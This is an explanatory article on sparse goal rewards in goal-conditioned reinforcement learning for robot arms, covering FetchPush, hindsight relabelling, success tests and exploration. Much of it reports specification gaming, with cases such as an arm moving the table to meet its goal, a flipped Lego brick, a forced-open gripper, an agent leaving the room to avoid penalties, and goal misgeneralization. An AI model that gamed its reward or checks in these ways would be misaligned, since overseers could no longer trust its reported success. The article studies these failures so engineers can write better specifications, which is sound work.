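# Sparse goal rewards and specification gaming in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning for robotic manipulation

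## Background: goals, rewards and specification gaming

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one controller to reach many goals. In robotic manipulation, where a robot arm moves objects, a goal might be the spot on a table where a block should end up, and the controller takes that spot as an input on every run. During training, the arm makes an attempt, a program scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest score, called a sparse reward, records only whether the arm met the goal, so the algorithm learns nothing useful from it if the arm never succeeds. A score that also rewards progress is often easier to learn from, but an arm can sometimes score well without doing the job, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

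### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot arm with a closed gripper has to push a block across a table to a target 20 cm to the left. The *state* is a complete description of the scene at one instant: the arm's joint angles and speeds, and the block's position, orientation and speed. An *action* is one command to the arm, here a small displacement of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights. An *episode* or *rollout* is one attempt at the task, from a start state to a time limit or other end. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of a tutorial on deep reinforcement learning, also distinguishes the state from an *observation*, which may leave out information, as a single camera image of the table leaves out speeds.

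After each action, the environment produces a number called the *reward*. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 usually reduces the weight of later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

A sparse reward might be −1 after each step that leaves the block off target and 0 after each step that finds it there. Policies that reach the target sooner then earn higher returns, even though the reward has no explicit term for speed. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used rewards of this kind to train a simulated arm, with a discount factor of γ = 0.98. If the block arrives and stays on target after ten steps of −1, the return is about −9.1. After thirty such steps, it is about −22.7. If the block never arrived and the episode never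 ended, the return would approach −50.

The *Q-function*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the gripper sits to the right of the block, a push to the left should have a higher Q-value than a move away into empty air. An algorithm that knew the Q-function of the best policy could simply pick the highest-valued action each time. It has to estimate that function from experience instead, and it does so with a consistency rule, the Bellman equation. For the best policy, on average over what might happen next,

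Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the highest Q-value available in the next state).

The push that puts the block on target earns a reward of 0 and leads to a state where the arm can keep earning 0, so its value is 0. The push before it has a value of −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1, and the one before that has a value of −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. Information about success spreads backwards through the estimates in this way. If no episode contains a success, every reward in the data is −1, every estimate drifts towards −50, and no action looks better than any other.

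### Learning from old data

An *on-policy* algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy using only data that the most recent version of that policy collected (OpenAI, *Part 2*), so it can't reuse episodes from earlier versions. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from data that other policies produced, including earlier versions of the same policy.

Off-policy algorithms usually store their data in a *replay buffer*. Each entry is a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, plus the goal if the learner is goal-conditioned. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a buffer of a million transitions and drew random batches of 128 for each update. Their main algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains two networks together: a critic, which estimates the Q-function, and an actor, which learns to output actions with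 high estimated Q-values.

OpenAI notes elsewhere in the same tutorial that a Q-function can fit the Bellman equation using any interaction data, as long as enough of it comes from the high-reward parts of the environment. Even a good fit does not guarantee a good policy. The data requirement is hard to meet with a sparse reward, because the high-reward part may be a small patch of table that the block has never reached.

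### Policies that take a goal

An ordinary policy trained to push a block to one spot must be retrained when the spot moves. A *goal-conditioned policy* chooses an action based on both the state and the goal. The matching Q-function, Q(s, a, g), is the expected return when the goal is g.

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) presented DG learning, an algorithm for agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot that gets a new destination with each job. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* fully defines DG(s, a, g) as the expected number of steps from state s to goal g when the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. This is zero if s is already the goal. Otherwise, it is one step plus the expected DG value of the best action in the next state.

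Kaelbling then used each move to update the estimates for every goal, a step that matters a good deal for robots. This works because the agent's goal does not affect which state follows from a given state and action. Kaelbling reported that the extra updates did not help with the current goal, but carried over so well to other goals that the agent learned changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than conventional Q-learning. The method required a table with one entry for every combination of state, action and goal.

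No such table can list every position of a block on a real surface. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with one learned function of state and goal, reasoning that neighbouring goals have similar values, just as neighbouring states do. In one test, they trained a network on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and its values could also guide an agent to goals in the fourth. The result is encouraging, but the setting was easy. The grid was small, they supplied the true values as training data, and states and goals had the same format, so knowledge about one could transfer to the other.

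Andrychowicz and colleagues built on this for robot arms. They gave each goal a *success test*, a rule that returns 1 if a state meets the goal and 0 if it does not. They also assumed an easy way to compute the *achieved goal*, the goal that a state in fact satisfies. For a pushing task it is just the block's present position. The reward follows directly:

- −1 if the state after the action fails the success test for goal g;
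- 0 if it passes.

Without discounting, the return under this reward is minus the number of steps the block spends off target. If a policy brings the block to its target and keeps it there, this return equals the negative of Kaelbling's step count, to within one step.

Many papers, including *A tale of two goals* (2025), use a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In a task that runs for a fixed number of steps, this is interchangeable with 0 for success and −1 otherwise, since adding 1 to every reward shifts all returns equally and doesn't change the ranking of policies. The choice can matter if the episode stops at the first success. Without discounting, a reward of 1 on arrival gives slow and quick successes the same return, while a reward of −1 per step gives quick ones a higher return.

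The goal changes what the arm does but not how the block slides, so an engineer can rescore a transition recorded under one goal using a different goal. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) credits Kaelbling with showing this first. The rescored data are off-policy because the policy would probably have acted differently under the other goal. Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this rescoring, or relabelling, to turn failed attempts into successes at other goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) still describes HER as the most common form of relabelling.

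### The Fetch pushing task

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), a technical report from OpenAI, introduced a standard version of the block-pushing problem. The task runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo and uses a simulated Fetch arm, a model of a commercial robot with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. It is now maintained by the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit for open-source reinforcement learning software. The details below come from the 2018 report and the foundation's *Push* page.

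The gripper stays locked shut, so the arm can only push the block. Each action consists of four numbers. Three set the gripper's movement along the x, y and z axes, and the fourth, which would open or close the fingers, has no effect in this task. The policy acts 25 times a second, and an episode lasts 50 steps, or two seconds, by default. Besides the goal, the policy receives 25 numbers describing the gripper and the block, including their positions and velocities.

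At the start of each episode, the simulator puts the block at a random place within 15 cm of the gripper along each horizontal axis, but at least 10 cm away overall. The target is another random point on the table, drawn from the same square. The arm succeeds when the block's position is less than 5 cm from the target. The reward is 0 for each step when this condition holds and −1 for every other step. Success does not end the episode, so if the block slides through the target and out the other side, the reward returns to −1.

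A 5 cm threshold is fairly generous, because a block 5 cm wide, like the one in the 2017 experiments, can pass the test without covering the target point. The 2017 experiments used an even looser threshold, counting a push as successful if the block finished within 7 cm of the target. Success rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable. To a lesser extent, comparisons between versions of the simulation also need care, because two of the later revisions in Farama's version list fixed faults in how it resets between episodes.

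Three companion tasks use the same arm and the same −1 and 0 reward. In *reach*, the arm moves its gripper to a target point without handling an object. Plappert and colleagues found this so easy that even partly broken code sometimes learned it, and they advised against drawing conclusions from it alone. In *slide*, the arm hits a puck across a slippery table towards a target beyond its reach, so it can't correct the shot afterwards. In *pick and place*, the gripper can open and close, and the target may be on the table or above it.

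### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

The default Fetch reward is *sparse* because it changes only when the block passes or fails the success test. A *dense* reward varies from state to state, so most actions change it. The Fetch tasks also offer a dense reward, which is the negative of the distance in metres between the block and the target. This reward is −0.20 per step when the block is 20 cm away and −0.10 when it is 10 cm away, while the sparse reward is −1 in both cases.

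A *shaped* reward has extra terms that reward partial progress, such as a small bonus for bringing the gripper close to the block. Writers often use "dense" and "shaped" interchangeably, and a shaped reward is usually dense. However, shaping adds terms to a reward that may still contain the success test, while the dense Fetch reward drops the test and uses only the distance to the goal.

That substitution can reverse which of two policies is judged better. For example, one arm might shove the block after five steps to a point 6 cm from the target and leave it there for the remaining 45. A second arm might spend 20 steps getting behind the block, which stays 20 cm from the target during that time, and then put it exactly on target. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting and the time the block spends moving.

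| | Sparse return | Dense return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 6 cm short | −50 | −3.7 |
| Reaches the target late | −20 | −4.0 |

The sparse reward favours the arm that completed the task. The dense one narrowly favours the arm that did not.

Shaped rewards for harder tasks have more parts to get wrong. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a 2017 project on stacking one brick on another. Its cost function had five fairly complicated terms, each of which had to be weighted carefully. When OpenAI announced the Fetch tasks, it called sparse rewards more realistic for robotics and encouraged everyone to use them.

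### Specification gaming and two other failures

In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By then they had collected about 60 examples, including a simulated arm that flipped a Lego brick over instead of stacking it. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which has done what it was designed to do. A better algorithm is more likely to find an obscure loophole, so a reward that worked with a weaker algorithm may fail with a stronger one.

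Whether a behaviour counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Plappert and colleagues report that arms trained on the Fetch pushing task usually learn a mixture of pushing and rolling the block. The success test measures only the block's position, so rolling passes. That is acceptable if the designer cares only about position, but if the block were an open cup of water, rolling it would still pass the test while spilling the water.

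An arm can also fail without exploiting a loophole. It may not learn the task, in which case the reward correctly stays low. Or it may learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

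In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish goal misgeneralization from a loss of skill. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that took the wrong order, it kept following and collecting negative rewards. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Only the first case is goal misgeneralization, because the agent remained competent. The agent's "goal" in this sense describes its behaviour, and the definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

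| | Reward in training | Behaviour | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to learn | Low | The task stays undone | Too few successes, or a weak algorithm |
| Specification gaming | High | The score is good but the task stays undone | The reward, or another part of the specification |
| Goal misgeneralization | High | The task gets done in training; in new conditions the agent competently does something else | Too little variety in training |

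Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation are not always easy to separate. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so they would consider a game whose coin never moves to be badly specified. Shah and colleagues do not call a failure gaming if every reward the agent received was correct. The two failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, when a designer writes a flawed reward and the agent then generalises badly from it. For an engineer, the practical difference is in how to fix them. More varied targets and start positions may fix an arm that learned "push left" because every training target lay on the left, but they will not fix a success test that accepts a spilled cup.

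### Easy to state, hard to learn from

The sparse reward for the pushing task takes one line of code, and its only adjustable number is the tolerance. It gives no partial credit for stopping just short of the target. But an untrained arm rarely or never reaches its goal, and *A tale of two goals* warns that this can prevent learning completely. An arm that has never moved the block to the target receives the same −1 whether it pushed the block close to the target or never touched it.

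Each remedy for sparse rewards changes either the reward or the experience the policy learns from. Extra reward for progress can change which policy is best, unless it takes a mathematical form called potential-based shaping. A dense reward that does lead to learning can still favour one way of doing the task. In an example from Plappert and colleagues, a robot hand might do best to grip an object properly before turning it, but a dense reward encourages it to turn the object straight towards the goal. A reward model, a network that learns to judge success from examples or human feedback, replaces the success test with an estimate that may be wrong. Relabelling and easier start states keep the scoring rule but change which goals and situations supply the successes that the policy learns from. The policy may learn nothing from the sparse reward alone, but an engineer who adds one of these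 remedies has to work out again what behaviour the training rewards.

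## Writing the goal and the test for success

An engineer who rewards only success still has to define it by choosing which properties of the state the goal describes, how a program measures them, how much error to allow, when to check for success and whether success ends the episode. In FetchPush, the simulated block-pushing task described above, the arm succeeds at any step when the block's position is less than 5 cm from the target, and the episode continues either way. These choices determine which behaviours count as success. The FetchPush test checks only the block's position, and in 2018 a user reported that an arm had met a goal by moving the table.

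### What the goal describes

A FetchPush goal consists of the x, y and z coordinates where the block should end up. It leaves out the block's rotation and speed, the arm's pose and everything else in the scene. Such omissions can be deliberate. Plappert and colleagues also built tasks for a simulated robot hand, and their test for turning a pen ignores rotation about the pen's long axis, which hardly matters. Several of their block-turning tasks specify a rotation but no position. The hand then doesn't have to keep the block at one spot on its palm, but a block that fell off and landed at the right angle would also pass.

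The opposite mistake is to include too much in the goal. Some researchers train policies *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings with no further practice, and treat any recorded state as a possible goal. If the goal is the whole state, a robot that only needs to put a cube somewhere must also reproduce the arm pose, gripper opening and speeds from the recording. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) instead defines a goal as a set of acceptable states.

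Their method pairs a reference state g with a query q, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each number in the state. A one means that the number has to match the reference, and a zero means that it can take any value. A state s passes the test if

(1/n) × Σ qᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε,

where n is the number of ones in the query and ε is a tolerance. If only the cube's three coordinates have ones, the goal set contains every state with the cube in roughly the right place, whatever the arm is doing. A query made entirely of ones brings back the full-state goal.

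The policy receives the query as an input, so a user can change the definition of success without retraining. During training, the method draws many queries and rescores the recorded data under each, which extends hindsight relabelling from single goals to sets of them. Across five learning algorithms and five simulated manipulation tasks, average success on the official tests rose from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0% with goal sets. Policies trained only on the variables in the official test reached 60.6%, but each can pursue only one kind of goal. In simple mazes, where the state contains little except position, all three approaches scored between 47% and 48%, which suggests that irrelevant variables caused the low success with full-state goals in manipulation.

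With this method, however, one algorithm's success rate fell from 82% to 54% in a maze task with a simulated walking robot. The method also needs a state made of separate, known variables, and Vélez García and colleagues did not test it on camera images or real robots.

Writing the query down makes its omissions explicit, but they can still let unwanted outcomes count as success. A query for the cube's position alone accepts a cube that is upside down or still moving. A query also can't cover anything outside the state. The 25 numbers that FetchPush gives the policy describe the gripper and the block, so no query over them could require the table to stay in place.

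When the goal is given as an instruction, the test also has to check which object the robot moved. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, bases its success label on the physical result, the requested object and any required order of actions. If the instruction is to put the small red block on the tray, a test that only checks for a red object there would also pass a robot that delivered the large red block.

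### Measuring the achieved goal

A program then has to compute the achieved goal from the state, and the choice of measuring point can matter a lot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) explains why the arm mentioned earlier flipped its Lego brick instead of stacking it. The program measured the brick's height at its bottom face, which rose when the arm flipped the brick.

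Coordinates also need a frame of reference. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, an arm trained with HER to slide a block to a target on a table achieved the goal by moving the table itself. The entry credits Chopra, who raised the matter in 2018 as issue 920 in the code repository of OpenAI's Gym.

The one-sentence entry doesn't explain the mechanism, but the wording of the test suggests one. According to the Farama Foundation, FetchPush gives both the block's position and the target in *global coordinates*, which are fixed relative to the simulated room. If the table slides 15 cm to the left with the block resting on it, the block ends up 15 cm closer to a target on that side. The test only compares the two positions, so it doesn't require the gripper to touch the block or the block to move across the table.

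If the program had fixed the target to the table top, moving the table would have shifted the block and the target together, and the arm would have gained nothing. But the same choice can fail in a reaching task. Irpan repeats a second-hand story from a friend about a simulated arm that had to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, which nobody had anchored to the floor. The arm learned to slam the table so hard that it fell over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm. Irpan had not seen a video of this.

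In both cases, the table was loose, and moving it moved one of the two points being compared but not the other. Anchoring the table would close both loopholes, whichever frame the designer chose. Chopra's report was about version 0 of FetchPush. Farama's version history starts at version 1 and does not mention the table.

It is sometimes right to define the goal in a coordinate frame that moves with an object. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), which trains robot hands from a single video of a person, measures distances relative to the target object. If the task were to put a cup on a plate, the cup would still count as on the plate after the hand had nudged the plate sideways.

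### How close is close enough

The tolerance determines how precise the arm has to be and how often it succeeds by doing nothing. Given the published ranges for FetchPush, the block should start within the 5 cm tolerance of the target in about 7% of episodes, so an arm with a 7% success rate may have learned nothing. With a 2 cm tolerance, the block would start close enough in about 1% of episodes.

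When a goal has several parts, the designer must also choose how to combine their errors. In Plappert and colleagues' hand-reaching task, each of the five fingertips has its own target, and the hand succeeds if the *mean* distance to the targets is less than 1 cm. The hand would pass with four fingertips exactly on target and the fifth 4.9 cm away.

The goal-set formula has the same weakness because it also averages. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a cube sits 6 cm from its target along one axis, with no error along the other two. A query for the three position coordinates gives 0.06² / 3 = 0.0012, which fails. If the query also includes three rotation angles that match perfectly, the average drops to 0.0006 and the misplaced cube passes. The formula lets ε vary with the query, so a designer can keep added requirements from loosening the original ones by lowering ε for longer queries.

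Separate limits that must all hold avoid the problem. For a grasp, *Video2Sim2Real* requires that the object:

- rises more than 5 cm above its starting height;
- finishes less than 7 cm from the target;
- ends no higher above the target than its own height plus 1 cm;
- is free of the hand, with a contact force below 0.1 newtons.

A hand that merely holds the object over the target would fail the last condition, however accurate its aim.

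### When the check happens

The goal in the Fetch sliding task is only a position, so a puck can meet it without stopping. Three example shots illustrate this, each in a 50-step episode with the usual 5 cm tolerance. The first puck slides at a steady 2 cm per step. It is 4 cm short of the target at step 21 and 4 cm past it at step 25, so it meets the goal for five steps before sliding away. The second reaches the target area at step 48 and is still moving when the episode ends. The third enters the target area at step 31 and stops there. The final column adds up the usual rewards of −1 and 0, without discounting.

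| Shot | On target at any time | On target at the end | On target for 8 steps in a row | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides through at steps 21–25 | Pass | Fail | Fail | −45 |
| Still sliding through at steps 48–50 | Pass | Pass | Fail | −47 |
| Stops on target from step 31 | Pass | Pass | Pass | −30 |

All of these shots pass the any-time test. The early puck fails the end-of-episode test, but the late one passes, even though it would have slid off a moment later. The per-step reward is clearly higher for the shot that stops, but a puck that slides through still earns slightly more than one that misses altogether, which would earn −50.

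Researchers count success differently, so their success rates are not directly comparable. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts an episode as a success if the robot meets the condition at any step, even if it lifts an object only briefly, and describes this as consistent with earlier work. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) reports success at any time and success at the end separately. The two scores show that some of its baseline policies occasionally reached the goal but failed to stay there, which an any-time score alone would have hidden.

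Requiring the robot to hold the goal is stricter, but it complicates learning. *Vegetable Peeling* (2024) trained a robot hand to turn an object to a chosen angle and hold it firmly. Delays and noise can make a policy swing back and forth around the right angle, so reaching it briefly is weak evidence of success. The hand had to keep the object within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the goal, with every fingertip touching it, for eight steps in a row. Success then depended on the recent past as well as the present state, and the policy could not tell whether it was one step or seven steps into the count if the two states looked identical. The researchers therefore gave it another input, the fraction of the eight steps already completed.

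### Whether success ends the episode

The sliding task could instead end the first time the puck reaches the goal, with the same reward of −1 for each step before that. The shot that slides through at step 21 would then score −20, and the one that stops on target at step 31 would score −30. The worse shot would score higher because nothing that happens after the puck first reaches the goal would affect the score.

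*AnyBody* (2025), a benchmark that covers several kinds of robot, sets the rule for ending an episode task by task. Its reaching episodes last a fixed time, because an arm often arrives still moving and has to learn to stay at the target. Its pushing episodes end as soon as the object crosses a boundary on the goal side. Ending early is safer here than it would be for the puck, since an object that only has to cross a line can't overshoot.

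Other rules for ending an episode can do more damage. Irpan describes a colleague's agent that had to navigate a room. The episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Because penalties inside the room were common and rewards were hard to get, the agent learned to leave quickly.

A sparse reward for pushing could have the same flaw. Suppose an episode ends when the block either reaches the target or falls off the table, and every step without success again earns −1. An arm that knocks the block to the floor at step 10 earns −10, while one that delivers it at step 21 earns −20. Failure can therefore score higher than success, even though the reward depends only on the success test. Running every episode to its full length removes this incentive, because the arm then keeps receiving −1 while the block is on the floor. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else also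 removes it.

### Loopholes and legitimate solutions

Ecarlat and colleagues (2015) aimed to build a varied collection of controllers that could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a follow-up in which the researchers disabled the robot arm's gripper so that it could neither open nor close. Surprisingly, the arm could still grasp the box. It pushed the box towards its own base, then swept the gripper quickly across the table so that the impact forced the fingers open around the box. The arm could then carry the box freely.

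These controllers came from evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of controllers and keeps the better ones, rather than from reinforcement learning, but the lesson about specifications still applies. The search rewarded new box positions, and only the hardware was meant to prevent grasping. FetchPush also relies on locked fingers to prevent grasping, and its success test would still accept a block that the arm had somehow gripped.

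Lehman and colleagues describe the forced gripper as undermining the experimenters' intent, but they classify a similar result as a legitimate solution. Another team used the same search algorithm, MAP-Elites, to prepare a six-legged robot for damage such as broken legs. The algorithm looked for the fastest gait at every combination of foot contact, from feet always on the ground to feet never touching it. The team assumed that walking with no foot contact was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

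Both results got around a limit that the researchers had thought firm, so surprise alone can't distinguish them, but the limits had different purposes. The foot-contact figures were a way to collect varied gaits for a damaged robot, and an elbow gait could be useful to one. The researchers presumably disabled the gripper to see what the arm could do without grasping, and the forced grip defeated that purpose. If they had wanted to keep a robot working with a jammed gripper, the forced grip would have been a welcome discovery.

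A practical way to decide whether a behaviour is specification gaming is to ask whether the designer, after seeing it, would add a condition to rule it out. *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a simulated arm that throws a box to its target or punches it so that it bounces over a ditch, and treats both as creative solutions. Whether a designer would rule them out depends on what the object is, as it does with rolling the block in FetchPush.

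The same judgement applies to *pushcut*, a behaviour that Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *SimpleVLA-RL*. They used a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. They first trained it to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of each task in a simulated benchmark, then continued with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. In every demonstration of moving a can to a pot, the robot grasped the can, moved it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into place without picking it up. It also learned to push in tasks that involved placing one object to the left or right of another.

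The robot earned the same reward for a push as for a grasp. Li and colleagues had also increased the randomness of the robot's actions to encourage exploration and removed a common penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Nothing in the second stage of training kept the robot using the method in the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues regard pushcut as a more efficient strategy that imitation alone would not have found. Success on the can task rose from 28% to 61% during reinforcement learning, though the policy may also have improved at other parts of the task. Their view is reasonable if only the can's final position matters, but less so if the demonstrators lifted the can for a reason, such as to avoid scratching the table. The demonstrations alone don't show whether lifting was essential. A designer who objects to pushing could use the lifting condition from *Video2Sim2Real*, which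 a can sliding along the table would fail.

Even a harmless surprise can be worth investigating. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which evolved controllers for a simulated arm took five times as long as before to learn to reach a point in mid-air. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the main motor, so the arm was repeatedly whipping its elbow round to turn its whole body with the momentum. The arm still reached its targets, so the success test alone would not have revealed the fault.

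### Whether sparse rewards are safer

A sparse reward has fewer terms than a shaped one, so a policy has fewer to exploit. Irpan suggests using one to fix the tipped-brick problem. If the arm earns a reward only once one brick is on top of the other, it gets nothing for tipping a brick over. Irpan adds that this sometimes works, but that the arm often gets too little reward to learn from.

The argument holds for the terms that a designer leaves out, but leaving them out does not protect against a mistake in the success test itself. FetchPush's sparse and dense rewards both use the distance between the same two points, so moving the table could satisfy either. Such cases show that a bare success test can be gamed, but not how often sparse rewards go wrong or how their record compares with that of shaped rewards. Lehman and colleagues selected their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest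 hits" collection, and the entry about the table gives no failure rate.

A test of the final position also doesn't measure how the robot moved the object or what else it disturbed. An arm that knocks over everything else on the table earns the same reward as one that works neatly, provided both deliver the block at the same time. Designers can add some of these requirements to the test. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) requires a robot that shelves a book to lift it without disturbing the book holder. A robot that pours beads from one bowl into another must not spill any while picking up the bowl, and must transfer more than half. It could still pick up the bowl cleanly, scatter 40% of the beads while pouring and count as a full success.

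*LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory tasks, uses a separate score to detect one kind of side effect. Suppose a robot has to add two parts to a tray that already holds four. It places both correctly but knocks one of the original parts out of its slot. A score that counts only transfers is 2 out of 2. The separate score counts every part that should be in place at the end, so it is 5 out of 6.

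Adding such conditions to a sparse reward makes the reward harder to earn. If every condition must hold, an episode that fails one earns no more than an episode that fails them all. An untrained arm that seldom gets a block to its target will even more rarely get it there without disturbing anything else.

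## Estimating whether the robot will ever earn a sparse reward

How long an arm takes to earn its first sparse reward depends mostly on p, the probability that the initial policy succeeds in an episode. An engineer can often measure p in an afternoon, and it is worth knowing before choosing a remedy.

### Why learning stalls

If episodes are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p episodes on average. At p = 0.001, that is 1,000 episodes, and about one training run in twenty will still have no success after 3,000.

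Until then every episode has the same return. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.98, the Q-values all drift towards −50. This is the lowest possible return, so it is also the lowest value that Andrychowicz and colleagues allow in the critic's training targets. Any differences between the Q-values are then accidental errors in the critic, and the actor can't learn anything useful from them.

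The first success provides only a little training signal. Suppose it comes after 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, and the block spends the last ten steps on target. The replay buffer then holds 50,000 transitions, of which ten have the success reward of 0. If each training batch contains 128 randomly chosen transitions, only about one batch in 40 will include any of those ten.

The robot also learns nothing about the task from some successes, such as those in the roughly 7% of FetchPush episodes that start with the block already within tolerance. Andrychowicz and colleagues discarded such starts in their 2017 experiments. An engineer who keeps them should still exclude those episodes when measuring p.

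### The bit-flipping task

Andrychowicz and colleagues reproduced the problem in a task with no physics. The state is a row of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ states, and each of the n actions flips one bit. Every episode has a random starting row and a random target row, lasts n steps, and gives a reward of −1 at each step until the rows match. An episode succeeds if they match at any point. The task is trivial for anyone who understands the goal, because they only need to flip the bits that differ, which on average is about half the row.

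They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network and picks from a fixed list of actions. DQN alone solved the task only up to n = 13. When they also replayed each episode as if its final row had been the target, DQN solved it up to n = 50.

A policy that ignores the target reaches at most n + 1 different rows in an episode, counting the starting row. The target is equally likely to be any of the 2ⁿ rows, so the chance of success is at most (n + 1)/2ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows.

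| Bits | Possible rows | Episodes per lucky success, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 585 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 27 billion |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 22 trillion |

Andrychowicz and colleagues write that standard algorithms are bound to fail above 40 bits because they will never receive a reward other than −1. DQN failed with far fewer bits. At 14 bits, random flipping should still succeed about once in 1,100 episodes. If these runs followed the schedule that the paper gives for its robot experiments, with at least 160,000 episodes, they would have included more than a hundred successes by chance. These were too few, probably because nearly every one was for a different target out of 16,384. An agent needs some success to learn, but that may not be enough.

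An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for reaching states that the agent has rarely or never visited. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that it would not help here, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to search. With 40 bits, even an agent that never saw the same row twice would need about 27 billion episodes to cover all the rows. They also tried a bonus based on visit counts on the robot tasks, where it brought some progress in sliding but none in pushing or in pick and place.

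### What theory says about blind search

Bonuses and similar methods do help when the states are few enough to count. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) describes a result that Whitehead proved in 1991. Suppose an agent keeps a table of Q-values that start at 0, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. No value changes before the first success, so the table doesn't record what the agent has tried, and the agent moves at random. The expected number of steps to the goal can then grow exponentially with the number of states.

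In a corridor with a trapdoor at every step, one of two actions at each position moves the agent forward and the other drops it back at the start. An agent acting at random needs about 2.1 million actions on average to get through 20 positions, because it has to choose correctly 20 times in a row.

Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the exponential growth disappears if every step gives a reward of −1 and the table still starts at 0. Each action the agent tries then immediately looks worse than the ones it has not tried, so the agent stops repeating itself, and the number of steps to the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states. Starting the table at 1 and keeping the original reward has the same effect. In both cases the initial values are optimistic, meaning at least as high as anything the agent could achieve.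 This qualifies the earlier point that a reward of 0 and −1 is interchangeable with one of 1 and 0 in a task of fixed length. The two rank policies identically, but they can lead to very different exploration from the same initial values.

Koenig and Simmons also proved, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, that no method can improve on the cubic worst case if it starts without knowing what its actions do. An agent that builds a map as it goes is much faster in some layouts but still needs a cubic number of steps in others.

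These guarantees are of little use for a robot arm. The bit-flipping task already uses the −1 reward, but with 40 bits it has about a trillion states, and a bound based on the cube of that number is too large to help. An arm's joint angles vary continuously, so a table can't list its states. A neural network also generalizes between similar states, so lowering the value of one action can lower the values of untried ones. Koenig adds that the proofs for Q-learning assume that actions have predictable effects. When the effects are unpredictable, a few unlucky outcomes can make a good action look so bad that a purely greedy agent never tries it again.

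Another way to bound the search is to count action sequences. With A possible actions at each of T steps, there are Aᵀ sequences, and in the worst case only one earns the reward. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that in that case any algorithm may have to try about half of the sequences for an even chance of finding the right one. With four actions and 50 steps, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ attempts.

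Few real tasks are as hard as a combination lock. Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state and transition in 155 deterministic games and grid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action with the best average result when all later actions are random. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Their *effective horizon* generalises this property by measuring roughly how many steps ahead an algorithm must check every action sequence before random play can identify the best next action. The amount of training needed grows exponentially with the effective horizon, which is usually far smaller than the length of the episode.

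None of the 155 environments involved manipulation, but the same reasoning applies to it. Averages from random play can rank actions only if random play sometimes earns a reward. If an arm almost never grasps a block by accident, every first action has almost the same average reward.

### Groups of attempts that all fail

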